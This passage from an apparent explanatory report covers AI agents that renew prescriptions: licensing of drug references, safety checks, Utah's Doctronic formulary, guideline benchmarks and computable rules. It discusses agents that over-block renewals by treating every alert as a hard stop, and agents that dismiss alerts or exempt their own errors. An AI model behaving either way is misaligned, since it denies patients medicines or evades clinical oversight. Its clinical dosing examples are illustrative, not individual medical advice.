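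NICE cannot give developers permission to use the British National Formulary (BNF), so it forwards their requests to the copyright owners. For its own guidelines, NICE requires written permission and a signed licence for any AI use, and it charges a fee for international use. Its open content licence does not cover AI.

These terms can also affect tools that use the BNF without training a model on it. A retrieval tool normally copies passages into the model's input, so a hospital that connected its agent to the BNF website would probably breach the terms, even though its doctors are allowed to read the same page. Copyright does not protect a bare fact such as a maximum dose, but British law separately protects databases, so extracting a large share of the BNF's doses would be legally risky even if the developer copied none of its sentences.

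### The checks on an order

Before a prescription reaches the patient, software in the EHR or the pharmacy can check whether the formulary permits the drug, whether the patient has a condition the drug treats, and whether the dose is within range. It can also check for allergies, duplicate treatments and interactions. Each check needs different data from the record.

Lisinopril should pass the formulary check almost anywhere because it is a cheap, common generic. It should also pass the indication check, which compares the patient's diagnoses with the drug's approved uses, because heart failure is one of them. A mismatch should prompt a question, since doctors may lawfully prescribe a drug for a use that its label omits, and the diagnosis may simply be missing from the patient's record.

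Her dose of 20 mg a day is within the label's range, but the label also takes kidney function into account. The usual measure for dosing is creatinine clearance, an estimate of how much blood the kidneys clear of a waste product each minute. For a woman, the Cockcroft-Gault formula estimates it in millilitres per minute:

creatinine clearance = 0.85 × (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × blood creatinine in mg/dL)

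Suppose she weighs 70 kg and her creatinine was 1.0 at her last test, 14 months ago. The formula gives about 61, which requires no change of dose. If her creatinine has since risen to 2.2, the formula gives about 28. For results between 10 and 30, the starting dose for heart failure on American lisinopril labels is 2.5 mg, half the usual 5 mg. A program that used the old creatinine value would pass the order without warning that its answer might be out of date.

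The reduced dose of 2.5 mg applies only to patients who are starting lisinopril, and doctors may then raise it. A program that treated 2.5 mg as a maximum would wrongly reject a dose that she may have tolerated for years. The program also has to distinguish two kidney measures, because the heart failure guideline's limit for spironolactone uses eGFR, which comes from a different formula. A patient can be above 30 on one measure and below 30 on the other.

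The allergy check has to cover drug classes as well as drug names. Lisinopril's label rules it out for anyone who has had angioedema (a dangerous swelling of the face and throat) with another ACE inhibitor. If the patient's record lists this reaction to enalapril, which is also an ACE inhibitor, a search for "lisinopril" would miss it. Allergy lists also contain many ordinary side effects that are not allergies, such as the dry cough that ACE inhibitors can cause, though a cough may still be a reason to change the drug.

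Renewals easily trigger the check for duplicate treatment. If the agent writes the new prescription before ending the old one, the patient appears to be taking two lisinopril tablets a day. An agent that learns to dismiss this warning may miss a real duplicate, such as another doctor's prescription for a blood pressure tablet that combines lisinopril with a diuretic.

Finally, the interaction check flags lisinopril with spironolactone for risk of hyperkalaemia, although guidelines recommend the pair for patients like her. A rule based only on the two drug names would produce the same alert whether a patient's potassium was normal last week or had not been tested in 14 months. A more useful rule would also check the latest potassium result and its date, and alert only if the result was too high or the test was overdue.

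If the cardiologist overrode the same alert when adding spironolactone, a specialist accepted the combination at the time, but perhaps no one has checked her potassium since.

### What an agent should do with an alert

Van der Sijs and colleagues reported that clinicians overrode 49 to 96% of alerts, so an agent that treated every alert as a hard stop would refuse or escalate many orders that clinicians would have let through. It would stop lisinopril renewals for every patient who was also taking spironolactone on the guideline's recommendation. Clinicians would have to review all these cases, so the agent would save them little work, and patients might run out of tablets while waiting.

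An agent that ignored every alert would also ignore the 4 to 51 in each 100 that clinicians acted on. Some of those would concern a patient with dangerous potassium levels. Training the agent to copy past overrides isn't a good solution either, because the agent could learn the careless overrides along with the sound ones. Clinicians dismiss some alerts after careful thought and others because they are tired of seeing them, and the record often doesn't show the reason.

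The agent would do better to treat an alert as a reason to look something up. A busy doctor may not open the laboratory results for every warning, but software can check them in seconds every time. For the lisinopril patient, the agent would find that the potassium test is overdue and could include this when it escalates the case. The doctor would then see the reason for concern, which the original alert did not give.

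This approach works only if someone has specified which data resolve which alert. Otherwise, the model determines which warnings matter, and it may generate a plausible reason to dismiss a serious one. A hard stop that the agent cannot override is still safer for the most dangerous combinations.

### Utah's list of 192 entries

The company Doctronic has an AI agent that renews prescriptions in Utah's pilot. The contract that permits this, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), has signatures from October 2025 despite being titled a draft. The agent may authorise renewals only for drugs in the contract's Schedule C, a formulary of 192 entries.

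Each entry gives an ingredient or combination of ingredients, one or two diagnoses and a broad class such as "Cardiovascular". None gives a strength, and only the lidocaine patch entry specifies a form. The list therefore identifies drugs mostly at RxNorm's ingredient level, whereas a pharmacist dispenses a specific product.

The rest of the product description has to come from the patient's existing prescription. Patients photograph the pill bottle or an old label, and the agent reads the drug and dose from the image. It then checks Surescripts, an American prescription network, for a more recent prescription and escalates the case if the dose or dosing schedule differs. The agent can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot change the treatment. For most drugs, this process makes up for the strengths missing from Schedule C. For example, finasteride treats an enlarged prostate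 at 5 mg and hair loss at 1 mg. Schedule C lists both uses in one entry, but the bottle shows which strength the patient takes.

Ketorolac, a strong painkiller, is more problematic. It comes as tablets, injections, a nasal spray and eye drops, and the entry does not specify which of them the agent may renew. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, the company's public version of the list, gives the brand name Toradol and excludes injectables, which seems to leave the tablets. But American labels limit ketorolac treatment to five days in total because of the risk of bleeding and other serious harm, so even the shortest renewal in the pilot, 30 days, would far exceed the limit if patients took the tablets daily. The list would not prevent such a renewal, but the agent might still refuse it on clinical grounds, because the agreement also requires it to follow medical guidelines.

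Medroxyprogesterone, a hormone, has a similar problem. Schedule C lists contraception as one of its uses, and Doctronic's page names both Provera, a tablet, and Depo-Provera, an injection. In the United States, the injection is the contraceptive, while doctors prescribe the tablets mainly for menstrual problems. Excluding injectables therefore removes the product that matches the listed use.

Lisinopril (entry 114) and spironolactone (entry 176) are both listed for heart failure, so the agent could consider renewing either drug for the 66-year-old woman. Schedule C does not show whether she should take them together, because it has no information about any of the 18,336 possible pairs among its 192 entries.

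Some of these pairs are much more dangerous than lisinopril with spironolactone. Entry 168 is sacubitril with valsartan, another heart failure treatment. Lisinopril's label forbids taking it with this combination, or within 36 hours of switching between them, because of the risk of angioedema. A patient whose cardiologist has replaced lisinopril with sacubitril and valsartan may still have an old lisinopril bottle. Both drugs are on the permitted list, so if she photographed that bottle for a renewal, her safety would depend on the prescription history and the interaction check.

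Under the agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the agent to review all the patient's medicines and supplements for harmful interactions, confirm allergies and ask whether appropriate laboratory tests have been done. But the agreement doesn't name an interaction database or give rules for particular drug pairs. An outside reviewer could therefore use Schedule C to verify that the agent renewed only permitted ingredients, but could not tell from the agreement how it should have handled lisinopril and spironolactone together.

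### The butalbital entry

The agreement excludes controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may abuse them. Yet entry 2 of Schedule C is acetaminophen (paracetamol) with butalbital and caffeine, a headache treatment sold as Fioricet. Butalbital, a barbiturate sedative, is a Schedule III controlled substance under federal law.

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) exempts some butalbital products from federal controls. The criteria date from 1967, when officials expected that enough of a second drug would cause unpleasant effects in time to deter abuse. To qualify, a product needs at least 70 mg of acetaminophen or 188 mg of aspirin for every 15 mg of barbiturate. Fioricet has 50 mg of butalbital, so it needs about 233 mg of acetaminophen, and it contains 300 mg. Fiorinal, the aspirin version, would need about 627 mg of aspirin but has only 325 mg, so it remains controlled.

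The exemption applies to individual products. DEA's *Table of Exempted Prescription Products* (2025) lists them by manufacturer, product code and form, and includes Fioricet capsules. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances Removal of Exemption Status for Inactive Butalbital Products* (2026) proposed to delete 160 of the 189 butalbital products because they are no longer on the market. An agent cannot determine a product's federal status from the ingredients in Schedule C. It would need the product code and the current table.

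Utah law may be stricter than federal law. In the Federal Register (2022), the DEA proposed to end every butalbital exemption, citing abuse and online sales. It named Utah as one of 15 states that already applied Schedule III controls to the exempted products. The DEA's May 2026 notice still treats active products as exempt, so the 2022 proposal had not taken effect by then.

When the parties signed the Doctronic agreement, the Utah Code's *Schedules of controlled substances* (2025) placed any substance containing a derivative of barbituric acid in Schedule III "unless specifically excepted". The DEA's description of Utah law suggests that the federal exemption does not count as such an exception, though someone could argue that it does. A State of Utah document about another drug explains that a substance is controlled if it appears in either the state or the federal schedules. On that reading,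 a federal exemption would not lift state controls.

Fioricet is therefore exempt under federal law but probably controlled in Utah, and the agreement appears to both list and exclude it. An agent that checked only the list would renew the drug, while one that applied the exclusion first might refuse. The state and the company should settle the conflict in writing, and until they do, escalating these requests is the cautious course. Gabapentin, a drug for nerve pain and seizures, raises no such conflict because Utah made it a Schedule V substance in May 2024, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Gabapentin Fact Sheet* (2024), and it is absent from Schedule C.

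### Tests of models on medication questions

An agent with the right reference still has to apply it correctly. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, Google researchers (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AMIE, an experimental system for medical conversations. They wrote 600 multiple-choice questions, called RxQA, from American drug labels and the BNF. The Royal Pharmaceutical Society, one of the BNF's owners, provided BNF content for the research.

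Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, drafted the questions. The researchers selected from those that Gemini could answer only when given the drug's reference text. Pharmacists from each country revised the selected questions and rated their difficulty. AMIE and six primary-care physicians, three per country, answered the questions with and without reference material. The physicians received the relevant text for each question, while AMIE had to retrieve it.

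| Correct answers | AMIE, no reference | AMIE, with reference | Physicians, no reference | Physicians, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | 53% | 74% | 47% | 67% |
| Harder questions | 51% | 58% | 42% | 48% |

Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. AMIE's lead over the physicians was statistically significant only on the harder questions. Reference material raised both AMIE's and the physicians' scores by about 21 percentage points on the easier questions, but by only six or seven on the harder ones. Even when given the correct text, the physicians got more than half of the harder questions wrong.

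These scores probably understate performance in daily practice, because the researchers chose questions that Gemini could not answer from memory. AMIE also ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now several generations old. The gain from looking things up is more informative than the scores. It suggests that an agent is less accurate without access to the BNF, and that access alone would not make its answers reliable.

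In the same project, AMIE and 21 physicians held text consultations with actors playing patients. Specialists judged treatment recommendations precise enough in 94% of first visits for AMIE and 67% for the physicians. Precision matters because a prescription needs an exact drug, dose, route and duration, but a precise dose can still be wrong. The participants wrote their plans as free text, without an ordering system. Palepu and colleagues expect that a real system, with its formulary, prefilled doses and alerts, would improve AMIE's performance.

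*Medication counseling with large language models* (Sabel, Wingren and colleagues, 2026) describes a Finnish team's prototype that has stricter limits and advises pharmacy customers on emergency contraceptive pills. One agent talks to the customer, another identifies her relevant conditions, and a third looks up which pills are safe for her. A written specification sets out each step of the conversation, including its goal, a risk score from 1 to 5, a test of whether the step succeeded and what to do if it failed.

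The difficult part is matching the customer's words to the reference table. A customer may say "coeliac disease" where the table has "severe malabsorption disorder", or mention asthma when the table lists it only for patients on certain steroids. At first, the team let the model choose the search terms. When several entries looked similar, such as potato starch and corn starch, the model sometimes picked the first match or none. The team then added a tool that returns the closest entries, and the agent should ask a follow-up question if there are several.

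The spelling check runs twice. The agent that identifies conditions uses a fairly loose similarity threshold of 0.6, and the agent that selects the pills uses a stricter one of 0.8, which still allows a small error such as "astma" for "asthma".

The same matching problem would arise in a renewal. If the lisinopril patient calls her spironolactone a "water tablet" and no other source lists it, the interaction check runs on lisinopril alone and finds no problem. Asking her the tablet's name would protect her more than using a larger interaction database.

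Even with these limits, the Finnish prototype could give confident wrong answers or skip a step when a conversation departed from the specification. Sabel and colleagues recommend that a person supervise such a system at first, with less monitoring as it proves reliable.

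## Clinical guidelines as rules a computer can run

Clinical guidelines cover questions that remain after an AI agent has the right tablet and an acceptable dose, such as what to do about a blood test that is 14 months old. Most guidelines are long documents that doctors read. A computable guideline restates the recommendations as explicit conditions and branches that software can execute, which works better for some recommendations than for others.

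### How panels grade a recommendation

A medical society or public body appoints a panel, which chooses questions such as whether adding spironolactone to an ACE inhibitor prevents deaths from heart failure. Reviewers find and summarise the relevant studies, and the panel then writes recommendations. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) notes that good guidelines typically follow a formal method such as GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation).

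GRADE has two ratings. The first is the certainty of the evidence: high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies starts at low. The panel lowers the rating if the studies had flawed methods, had conflicting results, were too small or covered a different kind of patient, or if unfavourable results seem to have gone unpublished. It can raise the rating if, for example, the effect is very large.

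The second rating is the strength of the recommendation. A strong recommendation means the panel is confident that the benefits outweigh the harms for nearly every patient the recommendation covers. A conditional recommendation means that the benefits and harms are closely balanced, the evidence is uncertain, or patients are likely to want different things. Software needs both ratings because one doesn't always predict the other. Strength usually rises with certainty, but a panel may strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if the disease is deadly and the treatment does little harm.

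Guideline bodies signal strength through wording, and their scales match only roughly.

| | Strong | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Panels that use GRADE | "We recommend" | "We suggest" |
| NICE | "Offer" | "Consider" |
| European Society of Cardiology | "Is recommended" | "Should be considered" or "may be considered" |
| What the clinician should do | Give the treatment to nearly every eligible patient | Decide with the individual patient |

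Turning a conditional recommendation into a hard stop changes its meaning. The panel expects many well-informed patients to choose differently, and a hard stop would take that choice away. The programmer would in effect be issuing a strong recommendation that the panel decided not to make. For example, a new European recommendation, reproduced by Guideline Central, says doctors "may" consider gradually stopping heart failure drugs in a few patients whose hearts have fully recovered, to accommodate the patient's preference. Software that blocked every attempt to stop the drugs would remove this option.

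Software can still require someone to make the decision and record it. For example, NICE advises clinicians to consider lower starting doses when a patient's eGFR is 45 or less. An ordering system could ask the prescriber to confirm the starting dose for such a patient without specifying the dose. An agent working alone has more trouble with "consider", because applying it takes clinical judgment and the guideline gives no test. The agent's builder must either write more specific criteria, and take responsibility for them, or have the agent escalate.

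### From Arden Syntax to SMART Guidelines

Arden Syntax, one of the earliest standards for computable medical knowledge, is named after the New York conference centre where its designers met in 1989. It divides knowledge into small modules, each with the logic for one decision. For example, a module could run whenever a potassium result arrives for a patient on spironolactone, compare the result with 5.5 and alert the doctor if it is higher. Connecting modules to hospital data was the hard part, because every hospital has to write its own database queries, which sit inside curly braces in the module.

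PROforma, which researchers in London developed in the 1990s, can represent a whole course of care. It describes a guideline as a network of tasks, which may be actions, requests for data, decisions, or plans that contain other tasks. A PROforma decision can list arguments for and against each option, so it suits conditional recommendations better than a simple if-then rule.

Clinical Quality Language (CQL) is a newer HL7 standard. Developers can use the same CQL logic to advise a doctor during a visit and to measure a hospital's performance afterwards. They often use CQL with FHIR, so a rule can look up the latest potassium result through a standard record type and a value set of LOINC codes. This reduces the curly-brace problem if the hospital has coded its results correctly.

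The World Health Organization introduced its SMART Guidelines in 2021 to help countries turn its recommendations into software. The guidelines add two versions between the prose and the finished program. The first sets out the data items and decision tables for health staff to check, and the second expresses them in standards such as FHIR and CQL. A health ministry can change a threshold in the decision table without reinterpreting the original document.

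All these formats require a lot of expert labour. *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier systems for patients with several diseases as safe and easy to explain but hard to scale. In one of them, experts had to attach codes by hand to the clinical goals in each PROforma guideline.

Language models may now do much of the work of turning guidelines into rules a computer can run. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, used GPT-5.2 to convert 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines into decision trees with 42,353 separate paths. They checked material from 500 of the guidelines, partly with another language model and partly with human reviewers, and found problems in fewer than 0.5% of the paths. They looked for contradictions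 and unsupported logic, but a hospital would want more checks before letting the trees guide treatment.

### The monitoring rule for the lisinopril patient

NICE's heart failure guideline, revised in September 2025, gives monitoring advice precise enough to write as a graph. It recommends kidney and electrolyte tests one to two weeks after a patient starts an ACE inhibitor, spironolactone or a related drug, and again after each dose increase. Once the patient reaches the highest dose she can tolerate, the tests continue every three to six months. She also needs a test whenever her kidney function "may be compromised".

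| Step | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does she take an ACE inhibitor, spironolactone or a related drug? | Go to step 2 | The rule does not apply |
| 2 | Does she have potassium and creatinine results from the past six months? | Go to step 3 | Test overdue |
| 3 | Has she started one of these drugs, or increased a dose, since those results? | Test within two weeks of the change | Go to step 4 |
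| 4 | Has anything happened since then that could harm her kidneys? | Test now | Go to step 5 |
| 5 | Is her potassium above 5.5 mmol/L, or has her creatinine risen by more than 50%? | Follow the local guideline | Go to step 6 |
| 6 | Is her eGFR below 30? | Refer to the heart failure team | Monitoring is up to date |

For the 66-year-old woman, the answer at step 1 is yes, because she takes both lisinopril and spironolactone. The answer at step 2 is no, because her last results are 14 months old. The program then stops and returns "test overdue". Her test is also overdue under the American guideline's schedule.

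The agent received a request for a prescription, but the graph's answer is about a blood test. NICE's monitoring recommendations don't cover whether to renew a drug while a test is overdue. A clinician might give the patient a short supply and arrange a test within days. Someone with clinical authority has to write that policy before an agent can do the same.

Suppose the new test shows a potassium of 5.2 and a creatinine of 1.4, up from 1.0. Her creatinine has risen by 40%, less than the limit at step 5, and her eGFR is roughly 41. If nothing else has changed, the program reaches the end of the graph and finds her monitoring up to date. With a potassium of 5.7, it would leave the graph at step 5, because NICE refers clinicians to local guidelines when potassium is above 5.5.

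A local guideline might resemble the 2016 Scottish guideline that *Renal function monitoring in heart failure* summarises. Clinicians first review and stop other high-risk drugs. If kidney function doesn't improve, they halve the dose of the ACE inhibitor, test again after one to two weeks and ask a specialist if it still hasn't improved. The Utah agent cannot change a dose, so it would have to escalate such a case.

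Even this short graph contains choices that NICE did not make. The six-month limit at step 2 is the loosest reading of "every 3 to 6 months", although it matches an older recommendation in the same guideline to monitor stable patients at least every six months. NICE doesn't define the baseline for the 50% rise in creatinine, so it could be the last result or the last one before treatment. Step 4 is the hardest for software. A doctor would ask about vomiting, diarrhoea or a new painkiller, but the record may not mention these even if the patient has had them.

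Guideline bodies can make their recommendations easier to program by wording them more precisely. NICE's *Update information* (2018) records that the committee replaced "regularly" with "at the 6-monthly clinical review" in a heart failure recommendation. The change was for human readers, but it also gave programmers a specific interval to code.

### Recalling or reading the guideline

The simplest way to build an agent is to rely on what the language model learned in training. Tan and colleagues tested this approach on 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines. For each recommendation, they generated a conversation between a doctor and a patient. In one task, the model had to identify the recommendation the conversation applied and name the guideline. In another, it had to continue the conversation, and a second model judged whether the reply followed the recommendation.

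GPT-5 identified 79.5% of the recommendations but followed only 63.2%. DeepSeek-R1 identified 89.6% and followed 50.0%. Clinicians who reviewed samples agreed substantially with the automatic judge. The models date from August 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably score higher, but the gap between identifying recommendations and following them is a reason not to trust a model just because it can recite the guideline.

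GPT-5 gave the correct guideline title only 29.7% of the time, and the other models did worse. A reviewer who doesn't know the title can't check whether the advice is current or applies in their country. Sources also matter in American device law, which accepts guidelines as a basis for decision support.

Giving the model the guideline should help, and the hospital can then update the guideline by replacing a document, without retraining the model. In MEGA-CDP, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, each model received the full guideline and a case that it could solve from the text alone. The test covered 7,458 cases from 440 guidelines.

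| Model | Correct decision, all facts supplied | Correct decision, model must ask for the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.4% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.1% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.9% | 26.7% |

The task in the last column is closer to an agent's work, because an agent has to find out what it needs to know. Some of the drop occurred because GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to complete the dialogue in the required format in more than a fifth of cases. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always completed it and still got more than half of the decisions wrong.

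Chen and colleagues also compared each model's steps with the path in the guideline, penalising steps that were missing, added or out of order. GPT-5.4 followed the path most closely when it had all the facts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right decision more often. A model can take nearly all the right steps and still reach the wrong decision because of one wrong branch. GPT-5.2 built both the trees and the cases, so some apparent errors may come from mistakes in the answer key.

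### Letting fixed rules decide

A third design uses the language model to extract facts from the record and leaves the decision to ordinary code. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, built such a system, called MedDEx. Its rules come in a pack with three parts: a list of conditions P, a set of calculations F and a decision graph G. The system handles a patient's record x in three stages:

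- Read: (ŝ, e) = M(READ, x, P)
- Execute: s = ŝ ∪ F(e), then O = R(s)
- Write: y = M(WRITE, x, s, Gₒ)

In the read stage, the language model, M, reads the record and returns a value, ŝ, for each condition, which it must choose from a fixed set such as yes, no or unknown. It also returns raw evidence, e, such as the size of a tumour or the date of a test. It doesn't work out anything that the rules can calculate.

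In the execute stage, the code applies the calculations F to the evidence and combines the results with the other values to form the complete patient state, s. The rule executor R starts at the first node of the graph and moves between nodes according to v(t+1) = δ(v(t), s), where v(t) is the current node and δ is the guideline's branching rule. It stops at an end node and returns O, the set of decisions that the guideline permits there. This stage uses no language model, so the same patient state always produces the same result.

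In the write stage, the model receives the record, the patient state and the guideline text for the permitted decisions (Gₒ), then writes the answer (y). If the guideline permits several options, the model still chooses among them.

For the lisinopril patient, the model would report that she takes spironolactone and give the date of her last potassium test. The code would calculate that the test is 14 months old and follow the graph to "test overdue". The model would then draft the message to her doctor. If the record stores the date as structured data, the code could read it directly, which would avoid the risk of the model misreading it.

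Lu and colleagues compared MedDEx with other designs on MEGA-CDP and on MedGUIDE, a set of multiple-choice questions from decision trees, mostly about cancer. Every design used the same small language model.

| Agreement with the reference answer | MEGA-CDP, Qwen3-8B | MEGA-CDP, Llama-3.1-8B | MedGUIDE, Qwen3-8B | MedGUIDE, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 83.2% | 74.3% | 68.8% | 66.7% |
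| Model with retrieval | 76.0% | 67.4% | 51.7% | 54.8% |
| MedDEx | 96.3% | 92.2% | 69.7% | 69.3% |

MEGA-CDP supplies the guideline with each case, so the single model wasn't working from memory. Retrieval may have done worse because it selects passages and can leave out the branch that applies to the patient. On MedGUIDE, MedDEx gained less than one point with Qwen3-8B because the rules often left several options open and the model still had to choose.

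The 96.3% depends on rules that matched the answer key by construction, because Lu and colleagues compiled them from the same decision trees that Chen and colleagues had used to create the cases. A hospital would have to write its rules from prose, with all the choices that the lisinopril graph required. The figure also isn't comparable with the 75.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because the two papers score answers differently. Qwen3-8B alone gets 60.9% by one method and 83.2% by the other.

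A narrower experiment gives better evidence for fixed rules. Lu and colleagues gave a language model and the rule executor identical facts about lung cancer patients, including the correct stage, and had each choose among nine treatment situations. The rule executor's choices matched the treating clinicians' plans in 79.9% of cases. The model's choices matched in 38.3% of cases when its prompt only listed the situations, and in 59.5% when the prompt included the guideline's entry rules word for word. Prompting it to reason step by step didn't help, and adding nine worked examples lowered its score to 35.4%.

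### Correct rules with wrong facts

Even correct rules can give wrong results if the facts entered into them are wrong. Doctors stage lung cancer by three letters: T for the tumour's size and extent, N for the lymph nodes and M for distant spread. MedDEx calculates the stage with fixed rules, but with Qwen3-8B it got T, N and M all right in only about 30% of Chinese records and 32% of English ones. Prompting the same model directly got all three right in about 3%.

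Errors in the individual letters add up. With another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, MedDEx got T right in 52% of English records, N in 71% and M in 67%, but got all three right in only 27%. When the researchers replaced the structured patient state with a free-text summary and the model's own guess at the stage, the same rules led to the right treatment situation in 25% of cases instead of 67%.

Missing facts are especially dangerous when a graph has a default branch. In the lung cancer rules, a patient with no distant spread, no completed surgery, no advanced lymph node disease and no large or invasive tumour falls into the last category, "resectable", meaning that surgeons can remove the tumour. If the model misses affected lymph nodes, it can wrongly place a patient in this category. Lu and colleagues let the model mark some facts as unknown, but they did not test a version that refuses to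 decide when an important fact is missing. The lisinopril graph needs to refuse in such cases, because a program that treats a missing potassium result as normal would approve the renewals that need attention.

This design lets a reviewer find the error. In one case, a surgeon had removed a 1.8 cm tumour, and one of two nearby lymph nodes contained cancer. MedDEx recorded the facts correctly and recommended the same drug as the clinician. A competing system recorded the node as clear, and its log showed the mistake.

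The three models that Lu and colleagues tested have only seven or eight billion parameters each, far fewer than the leading commercial models. They used GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to help write the rule code but did not test either model against it. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Sol had a weighted accuracy of 70.0% on MedGUIDE, while Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, reached 82.5% after training on the decision flow of guidelines. GPT-5.6-Sol still scored higher on RealMedQA, another medical benchmark.

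Large models therefore also misapply guidelines, but these scores don't measure how much a rule executor would help them. A frontier model would probably extract facts more accurately and make fewer branching errors, so the gain could be smaller than it was for Qwen3-8B. Fixed rules would still give the same answer every time, unlike the agents in PhysicianBench. Having a powerful model draft the rules once, for clinicians to check, also seems safer than having it interpret the guideline again for each patient.

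### Patients with several diseases

Most guidelines cover one disease, and their rules can conflict when a patient has several. Suppose the lisinopril patient also had type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease, and her creatinine rose 40%, from 1.0 to 1.4, after a dose increase. The Polish Society of Nephrology's statement, *Pharmacological Nephroprotection in Chronic Kidney Disease Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, suggests stopping an ACE inhibitor when creatinine rises by 30% or more. NICE's heart failure guideline does not call for action until the rise exceeds 50%. A program with both rules would suggest stopping lisinopril under the first and no action under the second.

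The grades help a little, because the Polish advice is a suggestion based on expert opinion and a program should not treat it as an order to stop. *Optimization of Renin-Angiotensin-Aldosterone Inhibitor Therapies for Evidence-Based Indications*, a joint appeal from heart and kidney specialists, argues that doctors stop these drugs too readily and should first try measures such as diuretics, a change of diet or drugs that bind potassium. In August 2026, *New ESC Guidelines recommend all patients with heart disease are tested* announced the European Society of Cardiology's first guideline on heart and kidney disease together, written with the European Renal Association. A combined guideline can settle such conflicts, but panels can't write one for every combination of diseases.

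Wu and colleagues tested whether language models could resolve the conflicts instead. They used four cases prepared by clinicians to compare a single AI general practitioner with a team in which AI specialists debated each conflict for up to five rounds. In one case, a 76-year-old woman took aspirin to prevent a stroke. The aspirin had given her an ulcer, and the drug protecting her stomach was worsening her osteoporosis.

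The single agent did about as well as the team. Most errors were omissions. For the woman on aspirin, even the agents that found the preferred solution, replacing the aspirin with clopidogrel, gave only two of the seven recommended actions. Doctors without decision support make the same kind of error, so the agents would have added little where doctors most need help. Four cases are too few to rank designs, and the models, including GPT-4o, are now old. Her case also shows that an answer key can quickly go out of date, because the original solution was to stop the stomach drug but current guidelines favour continuing it. The researchers accepted both answers.

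When two guidelines conflict, a renewal agent has good reason to escalate to the clinician. It can give the clinician both recommendations with their grades, which is more useful than a single answer that hides the disagreement.

### Outdated and local versions

In August 2026, the European Society of Cardiology widened its definition of "heart failure with reduced ejection fraction" to include all ejection fractions below 50%. It had previously classed those of 41 to 49% separately as "mildly reduced". British practice keeps the older classes, according to Red Whale's *Chronic heart failure*, a guide for general practitioners.

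A patient with an ejection fraction of 45% therefore has a different diagnosis in each system. The European guideline strongly recommends spironolactone or a related drug for this patient, while NICE advises doctors to consider one. The SNOMED CT code for reduced ejection fraction does not show which definition the doctor used. A rule should use the measured percentage if the record has it, and the code only if it doesn't.

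Definitions of heart failure also changed that summer. Hodson (2026), in *Global Experts Update Heart Failure Definition*, reports that an international consensus in June moved away from strict cut-offs and took account of differences by sex, age and ethnicity. This is sensible medicine, but it is harder to program than a single threshold. In July, the American College of Cardiology updated its advice on heart failure with preserved ejection fraction (Januzzi, 2026, *ACC Expert Consensus Decision Pathway Updates HFpEF Definition, Diagnosis & Treatment*).

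The parts of a guideline have different ages, so a single version number isn't enough. NICE marks each recommendation with a year. A label such as "2010, amended 2018" means the evidence review dates from 2010, but new wording in 2018 changed the meaning. A computable version should carry these labels on every rule, so that the hospital can find and retest the rules that an update affects. Developers should also work from the full text rather than a summary. NICE's flowchart *Chronic heart failure* (2025) carries a warning that it covers only part of the guideline.

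Local guidelines can also lag behind national ones. The Nottinghamshire APC's *Nottinghamshire Heart Failure QUICK Guide* (2025), from the county's prescribing committee, dates from February 2025 and is next due for review in February 2028. NICE updated the national guideline in September 2025. Unless the committee revises its guide early, a program that follows NICE's instruction to use local guidelines could replace newer guidance with older guidance. The program also has to identify which area's guideline applies to the patient.

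### Justified departures

A doctor may depart from a guideline for good reasons. NICE tells clinicians to take account of a patient's frailty, prognosis and preferences when choosing heart failure drugs and doses. A very frail patient may prefer fewer blood tests, and a cardiologist may accept a potassium of 5.6 for a few weeks while another treatment takes effect. In the lung cancer experiment, the rules disagreed with the clinicians in 20% of cases, some of which may have been justified departures.

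A program that checks only the potassium result would raise the same alert at every renewal. The record therefore needs a place for exceptions, with the clinician's name, the reason and an end date. The agent could then take a current exception into account and escalate when it expires. It should not be able to create exceptions itself, because it could then exempt its own errors from the rules. A written reason also protects the clinician, since guidelines can serve as evidence in negligence cases.

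Many departures from guidelines have no such reason. *Serum creatinine elevation after renin-angiotensin system blockade and long term cardiorenal risks*, a 2017 study, cites data showing that only 10% of patients who started an ACE inhibitor or a related drug had the recommended monitoring. Of those whose creatinine rose by 30% or more, only 20% stopped the drug, although guidance at the time advised it. The records rarely show whether a doctor chose to skip a test or nobody remembered it.

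If an agent made the six-month limit a hard stop, it would probably delay renewals for many patients only because their doctors had been slow to test them. It would do less harm by ordering the missing test, if it has permission, and asking a clinician to approve a short supply until the result arrives.

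## When clinical software counts as a medical device in the United States

American law can regulate a renewal agent as a product, separately from the prescriptions it handles. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces, defines a medical device by its intended purpose, so software that helps diagnose or treat disease can be a device, as a pacemaker is. In December 2016, Congress removed five kinds of software from the definition. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) lists them as administrative software, wellness software, electronic patient records, software that stores or displays data, and some clinical decision support (CDS). CDS gives a clinician information or recommendations about a patient's care.

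A company can sell exempt software without showing the FDA evidence that it works. If the software is a device, the company may need the FDA's authorisation before selling it, and has further duties for as long as the product is in use.

### The four criteria

Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Act exempts a CDS function only if it meets all four of these criteria:

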